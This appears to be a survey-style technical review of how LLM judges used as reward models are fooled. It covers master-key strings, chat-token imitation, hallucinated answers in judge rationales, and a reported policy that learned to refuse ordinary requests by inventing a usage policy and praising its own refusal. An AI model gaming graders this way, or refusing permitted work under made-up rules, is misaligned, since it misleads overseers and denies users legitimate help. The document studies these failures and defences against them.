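### Evidence that judges use their own knowledge

A judge may still use what it knows about a question without solving it from scratch. For example, it might recognise that the reference answer is right and approve the response on that basis. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of reliance on prior knowledge by giving judges false reference answers.

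In one experiment, researchers replaced the reference answers to factual questions from four datasets with wrong ones, usually of the same type, such as another person's name. Thirteen judges then graded two answers to each question, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. A judge that followed its instructions would approve only the second. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 92.7% with the original references to 35.1% with randomly chosen replacements.

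Accuracy barely changed when the replacement was the answer the judge itself would have given. This suggests that the judges could follow the instructions but often didn't when the reference contradicted their own answers. Greater size didn't help, and on one dataset Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-30B lost more accuracy than the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. GPT-5 was much more reliable and lost only 2.3 points on SciQ.

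Accuracy fell especially far on answers that matched the false reference, which the judges wrongly rejected. This is the opposite error to approving an empty response. But Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy of 35.1% implies that it also wrongly approved many answers. Half of the answers matched the reference, so even if the judge rejected all of those, it graded at most 70.2% of the rest correctly and wrongly approved at least 29.8% of them.

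These answers were complete sentences, so the experiment doesn't show how the judges would treat a colon, but it supports the broader idea that knowledge of the question can override the comparison specified in the prompt.

A judge can also supply a missing answer without knowing anything about the question, because the prompt contains the reference answer. In one of Li and colleagues' training runs, the policy responded to a problem whose answer was 120 by repeating meaningless programming terms. The judge, Qwen3-30B, approved the response and hallucinated the statement "THE NUMBER IS 120". General-Verifier also supplied answers in its written reasoning when responses had none. In both cases, it is unclear whether the judge solved the problem or copied the reference. If Qwen3-30B wrote the statement after its verdict, the statement can't have caused the verdict.

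### Response text mistaken for part of the prompt

An LLM judge receives the grading prompt as a single sequence of tokens. Labels such as "Reference Answer:" separate the parts of the prompt, and special tokens mark where the user's turn ends and the judge's turn begins. The response being graded can contain the same labels or tokens. If it includes the marker for the judge's turn followed by "YES", the judge may treat the verdict as already given. If it includes a second "Reference Answer:" label, the judge may compare the response with the wrong answer.

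Li and colleagues saw the second kind of confusion when they attacked a retrained version of Multi-sub RM. The retrained model approved 18 of 685 candidate responses, and 15 of these had a number, a new "Reference Answer:" label and the same number again. One used 31, although the correct answers to the questions were 218, 1,000 and 200. The judge seems to have compared the response with the reference that the response itself supplied.

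To find out how much of the problem comes from such text, Li and colleagues removed every control string that contained a special token, a role name such as "assistant", a label such as "answer" or "solution", or a verdict word. They deliberately removed too much, including strings with ordinary uses of "answer" and "yes", so the remaining strings should not work by imitating the prompt or stating a verdict. The table gives any-of-K rates from replacement tests that used strings found on models outside the judge's family.

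| Judge | All strings | After strict filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 98.3% | 94.5% |
| Omni-Judge | 30.4% | 1.4% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Almost all of Omni-Judge's measured weakness disappeared, while Qwen3-30B's hardly changed. Some reduction is inevitable, because any-of-K rates fall when there are fewer strings to try. Removing the same number of strings at random would show how much of Omni-Judge's drop comes from the content of the removed strings. But Qwen3-30B's result shows that ordinary text is enough to get approval on nearly every question. Removing special tokens from the responses didn't reduce Qwen3-30B's errors either.

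The filtering test also leaves out Omni-Judge's worst results. Omni-Judge, which is built on Llama, approved at least one string found on other Llama models for 99.1% of questions. In a sample of 265 such strings, 117 imitated chat formatting, but 130 were short pieces of ordinary text or formatting. The filter might therefore have removed less of the problem if Li and colleagues had applied it to these strings.

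A search that used Omni-Judge's own outputs supports the chat-format explanation. It found 526 strings that changed the verdict to TRUE, but 491 contained a correct reference answer to at least one of the 50 test questions. The other 35 were real attacks, but each worked on only one question. The strings that worked broadly came from general-purpose models, which often produced chat markers at this point in the prompt.

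Empty responses made up 88% of the false positives in Li and colleagues' 20 training runs with Qwen3-30B. Confusion about the prompt's structure is a poor explanation for these approvals, because an empty response contains no labels or markers for the judge to misread.

### A general leaning toward Yes

Some judges may approve too many answers, a tendency that *Beyond Consensus* (2025) calls agreeableness bias. In its True-or-False tests, judges had a high true-positive rate but a low true-negative rate, meaning they accepted most correct answers but rejected few of the wrong ones. Ordinary voting among several judges wasn't enough to correct this, because judges that share a bias tend to make the same mistakes.

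*Judging the Judges* (2024) models leniency with two probabilities. The judge grades correctly with probability $P_c$. Otherwise it ignores the answer and says "correct" with probability $P_+$. It follows that

$$\text{TPR} = P_c + (1-P_c)P_+ \qquad \text{FPR} = (1-P_c)P_+$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives $P_c = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$. For the earlier judge, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 12%, $P_c$ is 0.78 and $P_+$ is 0.12/0.22, or 0.55. When this judge's verdict doesn't depend on the answer, it is Yes only slightly more often than No.

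For Qwen3-30B, a TPR of 99.9% and an FPR of 2% on ordinary wrong answers give $P_c = 0.979$ and $P_+ = 0.95$, so its rare errors lean heavily toward Yes. The model assumes that this leaning is the same for every response, so it predicts that the judge will approve any wrong response, including "Okay", about 2% of the time. The judge actually approved "Okay" between 50% and 87% of the time, depending on the benchmark. More plausible mistakes might reveal more leniency, but a constant leaning can't explain why the judge approves "Okay" so much more often than a clearly wrong number.

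The overall approval rate can't reveal a leaning by itself. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that approves 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. If a share $\theta$ of a model's answers is correct, the judge approves

$$0.9\,\theta + 0.3\,(1-\theta) = 0.3 + 0.6\,\theta$$

The judge gives a score of 60% to a model that gets half of its answers right, but only 84% to one that gets 90% right. It overrates weak models and underrates strong ones, so the two kinds of error have to be measured separately.

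Giving a judge a reference answer can also change the direction of its errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that judges tend to accept wrong answers when they have no reference. In its own analysis, judges with only reference answers as guidance gave low scores to correct answers that the references omitted. The judges in the master-key tests all had a reference, so evidence of leniency from tests without one doesn't directly apply to them.

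A narrower and more plausible version of this explanation is that a judge grades real answers carefully but defaults to Yes when it finds nothing to grade. This would fit LLaMA3-70B, which is 92.5% accurate on VerifyBench but has an average false positive rate on master keys of 66.2% to 89.1%, depending on the benchmark. It doesn't fit GPT-4o, which approved a colon far more often than a comma.

### Which explanation fits which judge

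Every judge that gives a first-token verdict uses the simple readout, so the readout can't explain the differences between judges. The table lists the more specific explanation that best fits each judge, along with the main problem or gap.

| Judge | Best-fitting explanation | Main problem or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Uses its knowledge of the question, at least in mathematics | Approval depends strongly on the string, and most of the errors on NaturalReasoning remain without the question |
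| Claude 4 Sonnet | Sometimes solves the question | Its FPR rises on harder questions |
| LLaMA3-8B and 70B | Default to Yes when there is no answer | No test without the question |
| Omni-Judge | Mistakes response text for prompt structure | The filtering test left out strings from Llama models |
| Qwen3-30B | May supply the missing answer | The direct evidence is one example |
| LMUnit-70B | Mistakes response text for prompt structure | The transfer figures are inconsistent |

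GPT-4o isn't in the table because no explanation fits it well. Its FPR falls on harder questions, as self-solving predicts, but small changes in punctuation have too large an effect for that explanation.

The entries for the Llama judges and Qwen3-30B are the least certain. Zhao and colleagues removed the question only for two Qwen2.5 models. Repeating that test with the Llama judges and Qwen3-30B, and also with false reference answers, would help show whether they answer Yes by default or rely on the question or the reference. If a judge approved a colon equally often whatever the question and reference, it would probably be answering Yes by default. If approvals fell only when the reference was false, the judge would probably be checking the reference against its own knowledge.

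## Judges that reason before they answer

An obvious remedy for an unreliable one-word verdict is to have the judge write out its reasoning about the response, called a rationale, before it answers Yes or No. In published tests, this has helped some judges and made others much worse. It would solve the problem if judges approved empty responses only because they had no room to compare two answers.

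### What a rationale changes

A one-word judge computes $P(\text{Yes} \mid x)$, where $x$ is the grading prompt. A judge that reasons first samples a rationale $v$ and then computes $P(\text{Yes} \mid x, v)$. Its overall chance of approving the response is an average over all the rationales it might write:

$$P(\text{Yes}) = \sum_v P(v \mid x)\,P(\text{Yes} \mid x, v)$$

The judge gets more computation, since later tokens can build on earlier ones, and a person or a program can check its written steps.

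However, the verdict now also depends on the judge's own written reasoning, including any errors in it. The verdict token mostly repeats the conclusion already reached in that reasoning, as Xu found with fact-checking judges. $P(\text{Yes} \mid x, v)$ is then close to 0 or 1, and the false-positive rate depends almost entirely on which rationales the judge tends to write.

Sampling several rationales and taking a majority vote can reduce random errors. If a single rationale leads to a Yes with probability $p$, five independent ones produce a majority for Yes with probability

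$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

For $p = 0.3$ this is 0.16, and for $p = 0.7$ it is 0.84. Voting therefore makes a judge's occasional mistakes rarer, but makes mistakes that occur more than half the time even more common.

### Early evidence from choosing among solutions

Zhang and colleagues made the early case for reasoning judges by comparing their one-word Yes-or-No verifier with a version that wrote a rationale first. They fine-tuned Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on rationales and averaged the probability of "Yes" over 32 sampled rationales. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the training rationales for mathematics and was given a correct solution to work from. The finished verifier received only the question and the solution to check.

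In one example, a solution was wrong because it didn't account for the word "each" in a problem about two streaming services that cost $10 each. A conventional verifier, trained to output a score directly, gave the solution 0.999 out of 1. The reasoning verifier recalculated the price, found the error and gave the solution 0.0015.

Using the largest verifier to choose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. Much of a gain like this can come from having many solutions to choose from. On a set of abstract algebra questions, for example, the model alone solved 37.9%, compared with 50% when a conventional verifier chose among its solutions and 53.5% when the reasoning verifier did. Still, reasoning verifiers clearly outperformed one-word verifiers in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

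Choosing among solutions is easier than supplying a training reward. Only the ranking matters for choosing, so a verifier that overrates every solution equally does no harm. The solutions were also real attempts from a fixed model, which couldn't adapt to the verifier's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues left the use of such verifiers in reinforcement learning to future work.

### Step-by-step prompts and a vote of five

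Zhao and colleagues repeated their master-key test with four judges that had to reason step by step before outputting YES or NO. They sampled five outputs for each response and took the majority verdict. The table gives the average false-positive rate over the ten master keys, first with a one-word verdict and then with reasoning and voting.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA3-70B | LLaMA3-8B |
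|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% → 95.5% | 12.8% → 87.6% | 83.4% → 96.7% | 79.1% → 77.9% |
| MATH | 78.7% → 81.0% | 22.1% → 51.6% | 87.7% → 82.8% | 85.6% → 42.5% |
| AIME | 54.0% → 38.1% | 3.9% → 4.2% | 89.1% → 57.4% | 82.0% → 7.9% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% → 5.3% | 9.0% → 34.6% | 66.2% → 43.4% | 55.0% → 30.8% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% → 34.5% | 15.2% → 23.9% | 76.6% → 66.8% | 83.0% → 48.4% |
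| Average | 66.8% → 50.9% | 12.6% → 40.4% | 80.6% → 69.4% | 76.9% → 41.5% |

Three of the four averages fell, but none fell below 40%. Qwen2.5-7B, which was the most robust of the four when it gave a one-word verdict, got worse on every benchmark. Qwen2.5-72B improved greatly on Multi-subject RLVR but got worse on GSM8K.

The experiment changed the prompt, the number of samples and the temperature (from 0 to 0.2) together, so it can't measure the effect of each. Voting alone is unlikely to explain the largest changes, such as the rise in Qwen2.5-7B's rate on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%. The majority of five one-word verdicts would usually match the verdict at temperature 0, which is always the more probable word.

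The mathematics results suggest that reasoning encourages judges to solve the question themselves, which works best for strong judges and easy problems. With reasoning, all four judges had their highest rate on GSM8K, a lower one on MATH and the lowest on AIME, and the larger judge in each family had the higher rate on all three benchmarks. With one-word verdicts, only Qwen2.5-72B's rates had followed that order across the benchmarks.

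The choice of key also mattered less. On AIME, Qwen2.5-72B's approval rates for a blank space and "Solution" were 73 percentage points apart with one-word verdicts, but 42.0% and 45.7% with reasoning. These rates are indirect evidence of whether the judges solved the problems, and reading the rationales would show whether they did.

### Reasoning as something to attack

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that specialised verifiers that reasoned first were easier to fool than those that gave a verdict directly. They tested 13 kinds of empty, meaningless or manipulative answers on 471 mathematics problems. General-Verifier, which reasons first, approved 22.1% of answers that opened with a false assurance of correctness and 18.1% of gibberish answers. xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict directly, approved 0.2% and 0.0% respectively.

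They suggest two reasons. A misleading phrase can influence the rationale and, through it, the verdict, while a direct verdict has no rationale to influence. Training on a simple choice between correct and incorrect may also teach a verifier to ignore irrelevant wording. The comparison can't separate these explanations because the verifiers differ in training data and base model as well as format. Many general-purpose judges with one-word verdicts do badly on master keys, so xVerify's training probably contributes a lot to its robustness.

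General-purpose judges did better in this test than Zhao and colleagues' results suggest. Qwen2.5-72B reasoned before its verdict in both studies, but approved an average of only 1.2% of Huang and colleagues' answers. Huang and colleagues mention adding the question to the prompt only for fine-tuned verifiers. If the general-purpose judges' prompts left it out, those judges couldn't solve the question, which may explain the difference.

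They also used several verifiers to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. A rule-based checker graded each response first, and the language model then graded only the responses that the rules rejected. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning verifier they had fine-tuned worked well for about 450 steps. Its rewards then rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades for the same responses fell. The policy had learned to output a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish.

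The same reasoning model without the fine-tuning led to no visible reward hacking, although it approved 23.6% of empty symbols in the static test. xVerify-3B's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout its run. These runs show that a direct verdict can be a stable reward and a reasoning verifier can fail, but not that reasoning caused the failure.

### A judge that supplied the missing answer

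Li and colleagues used General-Verifier as the reward in five training runs with their half-billion-parameter policy. All five runs collapsed, and about half of the 8,000 responses in each were false positives. By comparison, five of the ten MATH runs with Qwen3-30B's one-word verdicts collapsed.

The policy's responses often broke off before reaching an answer. General-Verifier wrote an answer into its rationale as if the response had contained it and then approved the response. Its prompt included instructions not to solve the question and to check only whether the student's answer matched the correct one.

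For example, suppose the reference answer is 120 and the student's response stops halfway through a calculation. A careful judge would write in its rationale that the student gave no answer, and its verdict would be No. If the judge instead writes that the student answered 120, it will probably answer Yes, because the invented answer does match the reference.

The five runs show that adding a rationale doesn't by itself prevent collapse. It's unclear from them whether General-Verifier would have done better with a one-word verdict, because it differs from Qwen3-30B in both size (1.5 billion parameters versus 30 billion) and training. A fair test would train the same policy twice with the same judge, once with a rationale and once without.

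As with the answers Omni-Judge extracts, a program could catch this particular error by searching the response for the answer the judge attributes to the student. This would work for short numerical answers but less reliably for answers the judge paraphrases.

### Reasoning judges in open-ended training

The most favourable training results for reasoning judges come from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They studied open-ended requests, such as essays, which have no reference answer. Their "gold-standard" judge was a strong reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They used these scores to train smaller judges and later to evaluate the policies trained with those judges.

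The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and scores (distillation), then went through reinforcement learning with GRPO. The reward for a policy was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, as in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. For the non-reasoning judges, this is much like a first-token verdict with ten possible words instead of two.

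Liu and colleagues trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps. The policies eventually earned close to the maximum score from nearly every judge used in training, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b depended on which judge had been used. The table gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary responses (Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement) and how the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b changed.

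| Judge used in training | Agreement | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, without distillation | 86.0 | Failed to stay high |
| 4B, reasoning, with distillation | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, with distillation | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

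A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary responses didn't predict whether policies would learn to exploit the judge. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics agreed slightly more often than either distilled judge, yet the policies trained against it still learned to exploit it. Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed the exploitation, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it at any of the four strengths tested.

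Longer reasoning helped. Liu and colleagues trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on short, medium and long reasoning, which averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Policies trained with the short-reasoning judge showed the most severe reward hacking, and those trained with the long-reasoning judge generally got the highest scores from gpt-oss-120b. At 982 tokens per verdict, the judge would write about 500,000 tokens per training step in the earlier example of 512 responses per step. Liu and colleagues used as many GPUs for the reasoning judges as for training the policy.

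These high scores didn't mean that the responses were good. Liu and colleagues read outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests. In all 100 examples they inspected, it wrote that a usage policy prohibited the request, made up the text of that policy, and added an assessment praising the refusal.

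The gold-standard judge accepted the invented policy as real, even though its prompt told it to check for attempts to manipulate the score. In a published example, the judge repeated in its rationale that the policy forbids the essay, called the refusal correct and concluded that "There's no adversarial content." It gave the response a 9. As with General-Verifier, the verdict followed from a false premise in the rationale. Warning against this specific strategy in the prompt didn't fix the problem.

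The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing questions of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that compares pairs of responses, the policy scored 89.6%, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical questions. Another policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared two responses at a time, learned to add false instructions and praise for its own answer. It scored 90.8% on the creative-writing questions and 86.2% on the technical ones.

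Distillation could plausibly explain both the high scores and the manipulation. A small judge that imitates gpt-oss-120b's reasoning probably also acquires some of its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool the small judge can fool the large one too. Without distillation, the small judge shared fewer of these weaknesses, and gpt-oss-120b gave the resulting responses low scores. The failures of the non-reasoning judges are therefore easier to detect in practice, since a second judge would expose them, whereas it took human readers to detect the invented policies.

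The study doesn't directly test Yes-or-No grading against a reference answer. A made-up rule can be a persuasive excuse for not writing an essay, but it would be much less convincing where the reference answer is a specific number, such as 432. The results show that a rationale can make a reward agree more closely with a stronger judge without bringing it closer to what people want.

### Is the verdict settled before the rationale begins?

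A rationale can improve a verdict only if the rationale affects the verdict. A judge might instead decide on Yes while reading the response and then write a justification. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) uses the term "rationalization bias" for plausible but misleading explanations that cite features that didn't cause the decision. It proposes a test that changes an irrelevant cue while keeping the material being judged fixed. If the decision or the rationale changes, the cue has influenced the judge.

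Several studies have found early signs of the outcome in models' activations. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained linear classifiers on hidden states after the first few reasoning tokens to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and their accuracy was high. However, the models were solving problems, not judging responses, and the classifiers could also have been detecting how easy each question was. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), a position paper, argues more broadly that hidden states often carry a decisive part of the computation before it appears in the text, although it adds that this depends on the task.

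Research on judges is consistent with this, but it doesn't show whether a judge's rationale influences the verdict that follows. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) used activations from before the verdict to predict whether four judges would change their choice when two responses swapped places. The predictions worked, but the paper notes that they don't show that the judges used this information. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) edited the activations of 41 judges. The edits first changed the verdict at a median of 58% of the way through the network's layers, before the verdict could be read from the activations. This is causal evidence about where in the network a verdict forms.

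Removing the rationale is a more direct test, since a verdict already settled should stay the same without it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) checked whether judges preferred the same response when scoring two responses separately and when comparing them directly. Most judges became less consistent without a rationale. On the harder questions, Qwen3-30B's results worsened by 52%, while a few strong models, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed stable or improved slightly. Written reasoning therefore seems to affect weaker judges more, at least on hard comparisons.

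The master-key results also count against the idea that verdicts are always settled in advance. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B's false-positive rate rose by 75 percentage points with reasoning and voting, so at least three quarters of its verdicts must have changed from a correct No to a wrong Yes. But the rise doesn't prove that the rationale caused it, because the new prompt could have led the judge to commit to Yes before it wrote anything.

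Editing the rationale would be a better test. In General-Verifier's case, researchers could replace the invented answer with a statement that the student gave none, and let the judge continue from there. If the verdict changed to No, the invented answer would have caused the approval. If it stayed Yes, the judge would have approved the response for some other reason.

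## Retraining judges and cleaning their inputs

Hardening means fine-tuning a judge to reject responses it used to wrongly approve. The judge can keep its one-word format, so a verdict takes no more compute than before. The Master-RMs, the two judges with the lowest false-positive rates on master keys, were trained this way.

### Teaching a judge to reject solution openings

Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 graded responses that Su and colleagues had released. Qwen2.5-7B had written the responses, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had labelled each one YES or NO. The researchers added 20,000 examples labelled NO, which they made by sampling questions from the same data, having GPT-4o-mini solve them step by step, and keeping only the first sentence of each solution. A typical one says that the solver needs to find the mode, median and average of some donations, but gives none of them.

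They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on all 180,000 examples, minimising

$$L = -\sum \log P_\theta(y \mid q, o, a^*)$$

where $y$ is the correct label for response $o$. If the judge gives NO a probability of 0.2 on a truncated opening, that example adds 1.61 to the loss. At a probability of 0.99, it adds only 0.01.

The table compares the results with the untrained 7-billion-parameter model and with Multi-sub RM, which Su and colleagues trained from the same model on the 160,000 examples alone.

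| Judge | Average FPR | Worst FPR | Agreement with humans (kappa) | VerifyBench accuracy | Accuracy on harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 | 89.05% | 80.2% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 95.00% | 82.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 | 94.45% | 84.4% |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 | 95.15% | 86.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary graded examples, which reduced the average FPR from 12.6% to 1.1%. The truncated openings mainly helped with the worst cases. The labels came from Qwen2.5-72B, which approves master keys 66.8% of the time. The smaller judges probably avoided this weakness because the labelled responses were mostly real attempts, which Qwen2.5-72B grades well.

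The training data contained none of the ten master keys. Master-RM-7B also rejects punctuation almost every time, although the added examples were all sentences, so it learned more than a list of phrases to reject. Its remaining errors are nearly all on NaturalReasoning. However, Li and colleagues found other strings by automatic search, and the model approved at least one of them on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the dataset.

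Both Master-RMs still output only YES or NO. A judge can therefore resist contentless responses and agree well with human graders without writing any reasoning.

### Hardening with strings from an automatic search

Li and colleagues used the control strings from their search as training data. For each judge they built 10,000 examples, half approvals and half rejections, from about 1,320 questions that they kept out of the tests. In the approvals, the response was the reference answer, usually after a short lead-in such as "Therefore,". The rejections were split roughly equally among three kinds of response: a control string alone, a wrong answer borrowed from another question, and a control string inside a sentence that seems to state an answer.

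They trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which leaves the judge's original weights unchanged and adds a small correction to each weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. With $r = 4$, the correction to a 3,584 by 3,584 weight matrix has 28,672 trainable numbers, while the matrix itself has 12.8 million. Training on one H100 GPU took 10 minutes for Multi-sub RM and 24 minutes for Omni-Judge. Training Qwen3-30B took 8.3 hours on four H100s.

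The choice of control strings mattered a great deal for Omni-Judge. Li and colleagues compared uniform sampling, in which every string is equally likely to be selected, with a method that gives nine classes of string equal exposure by picking a class at random and then a string from it. One class contains short pieces of ordinary text and formatting, and another contains imitations of the prompt's reference-answer label. The other seven contain special tokens, mostly ones that mark turns in a chat.

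Omni-Judge's 265 training strings came from Llama models. The two largest classes made up 230 of them, while five classes had two strings each. Sampling the strings uniformly would draw about 13 of the roughly 1,666 bare-string rejections from each two-string class, while giving every class equal exposure would draw about 185.

The next table gives any-of-K rates, averaged over four datasets. "Same family" means strings found on models related to the judge, and those models also supplied the strings used to train it. "Other families" means strings found on unrelated models.

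| Judge | Test strings | Before hardening | Uniform sampling | Equal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | Same family | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Omni-Judge | Other families | 30.4% | 32.3% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | Same family | 99.4% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | Other families | 98.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Multi-sub RM | Same family | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| Multi-sub RM | Other families | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

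The sampling method made little difference for the two Qwen-based judges. For Omni-Judge, uniform sampling removed the weakness to strings like those in training but made the judge slightly worse, on average, on strings from other families. The decline was much larger on Multi-subject RLVR, where the rate of wrong approvals rose from 34.0% to 71.7%. Imitations of the reference-answer label caused 99% of these wrong approvals, but made up only two of the 265 training strings. Equal exposure reduced the rate to 17.0%. It also reduced the rate on GSM8K to 7.0%, compared with 40.3% under uniform sampling, but hardly helped on AIME or MATH.

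Equal exposure helps only if the classes are well chosen. Li and colleagues also grouped the strings automatically, once by which questions they worked on and once by how similar their text was. When they gave those groups equal exposure, Omni-Judge still had rates of 96.8% and 99.6% on other families' strings. The nine classes are at least easy to apply consistently, since a short rule-based program and two language models assigned the strings to them with pairwise kappas of 0.93 or more. But this agreement doesn't show that the classes cover every kind of string that could work.

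The hardened judges in the table approved at least 99.9% of correct answers. However, these answers had the same short format as the training examples, so the figure doesn't show whether the judges still approve full-length correct solutions.

### How many strings to train on

Training on more strings didn't reliably make Omni-Judge more robust. Li and colleagues trained separate versions on different numbers of strings, on the ten most successful strings, and on the ten master keys.

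| Training strings | FPR, same family | FPR, other families | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, from five classes | 0.0% | 1.3% | 83.5% |
| 10, covering all nine classes | 0.1% | 4.0% | 100% |
| 20, spread over classes | 0.0% | 12.5% | 100% |
| 50, spread over classes | 0.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| All 265, with equal exposure | 0.2% | 10.0% | 100% |
| 10 most successful strings | 1.3% | 98.2% | 100% |
| 10 master keys | 0.5% | 15.0% | 100% |

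After hardening with five strings, the judge wrongly rejected about one in six correct answers. After hardening with fifty, it approved all the correct answers but was far more vulnerable to strings from other families than it had been originally. Testing only strings from the training family would not have revealed this, because the fifty-string version looks almost perfect on them.

Li and colleagues blame the failure on imbalance, since 41 of the 50 strings came from just two classes. That fits the poor result for the ten most successful strings, which were chosen without regard to class. But each row comes from a single training run with one random seed, so ten strings may not be the best number, and fifty may not always fail. A similar sweep on Multi-sub RM avoided the failure, with rates between 0.5% and 1.0% at every size from 5 to 50, though that model was already robust before this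 training.

The last row needs a correction because Li and colleagues wrongly describe the ten master keys as the Master-RM recipe. Zhao and colleagues trained on truncated openings and used the ten keys only for testing, so the 15.0% doesn't measure how well their recipe would protect Omni-Judge.

### Strings that the judges had not seen

Li and colleagues repeated their search on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B with a new random seed and found 3,954 strings that the original search on those models had missed. Omni-Judge approved at least one of these strings on 12.25% of questions after training with equal exposure, and on 31.0% after uniform sampling. With uniform sampling, the rates were 8.75% for Multi-sub RM and 10.25% for Qwen3-30B.

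For the two Qwen-based judges, these rates are about 20 times as high as on the earlier strings from other families. The comparison exaggerates the difference because these are any-of-K rates and the new set is more than nine times as large. Li and colleagues don't report single-string rates for this test. Still, hardening clearly left weaknesses that another run of the same search could find.

They also ran the search on the hardened judges' own outputs and found no successful strings among 50 candidates for Omni-Judge or 807 for Qwen3-30B. Fifty is a small sample, since a test of that size would find none about 8% of the time even if 5% of candidates worked.

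A hardened judge might have learned only to recognise control strings, without getting better at grading. Li and colleagues checked this by giving the hardened Omni-Judge wrong answers without any strings. It approved 9 of 11,400 on MATH and 1 of 5,700 on Multi-subject RLVR. These rates rule out a new tendency to approve ordinary mistakes, but they don't show better grading, because the original judge also rejected nearly all such answers. The training experiment is a better test because the policy wrote its own responses.

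### Training a policy with the hardened judge

Li and colleagues repeated their GRPO experiment with a hardened Qwen3-30B, using the version trained with uniform sampling. They again did ten runs on each dataset with the same half-billion-parameter policy.

| | MATH, original judge | MATH, hardened judge | GSM8K, original judge | GSM8K, hardened judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean false positives per run | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
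| Median false positives per run | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Runs with at least 200 false positives | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Runs ending with responses under 30 words on average | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Approvals that were correct | 52.5% | 87.9% | 78.6% | 96.7% |
| Responses that were correct | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

The improvement doesn't depend on the few extreme runs with the original judge. If every run with the original judge is paired with every run with the hardened one on the same dataset, the original judge made more false approvals in 97 of the 100 pairs on MATH and 94 on GSM8K.

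The judge approved 74 empty responses across the 20 runs, down from 11,594. The hardening data came from the automatic search, not from the policy's outputs, so the judge had learned to reject more than the strings it trained on. The policy also solved more problems, which suggests the judge was still approving enough correct solutions for the policy to learn from.

Hardening didn't stop every policy from shortening its responses. One GSM8K run ended with empty responses, although the judge made only 68 false approvals during the run and about 91% of its approvals were correct. Rewards for empty responses can therefore explain little of the shortening. Once the policy writes almost only empty responses, even accurate verdicts can't correct it, because identical rewards produce no update. Li and colleagues' count of zero collapsed runs excludes this kind of failure because it is based only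 on false positives.

Li and colleagues used Omni-Judge to test whether equal exposure protects training better than uniform sampling. The comparison was inconclusive because the policy never exploited even the original judge.

### Cleaning responses before the judge reads them

Input cleaning changes the response instead of the judge. A program removes special tokens and standardises spaces and line breaks before the judge reads the response. This takes almost no compute and should prevent a response from imitating the start of the judge's own turn.

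When Li and colleagues cleaned the control strings this way, Qwen3-30B approved at least one on 97% of questions, compared with 96% without cleaning. The one-point difference is within sampling error. Cleaning failed because ordinary words are enough to get this judge's approval, and a program can't delete those without damaging valid solutions. Cleaning may even create a new problem, because removing the special tokens from a response that contains nothing else leaves an empty response, which the original Qwen3-30B often approves.

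Cleaning might work better for Omni-Judge. Its measured weakness to other families' strings nearly disappeared when Li and colleagues left out strings with recognisable markers and labels. But they tested cleaning only on Qwen3-30B, and leaving a string out of a test is different from cleaning it, because the judge could still approve the text that remains after cleaning.

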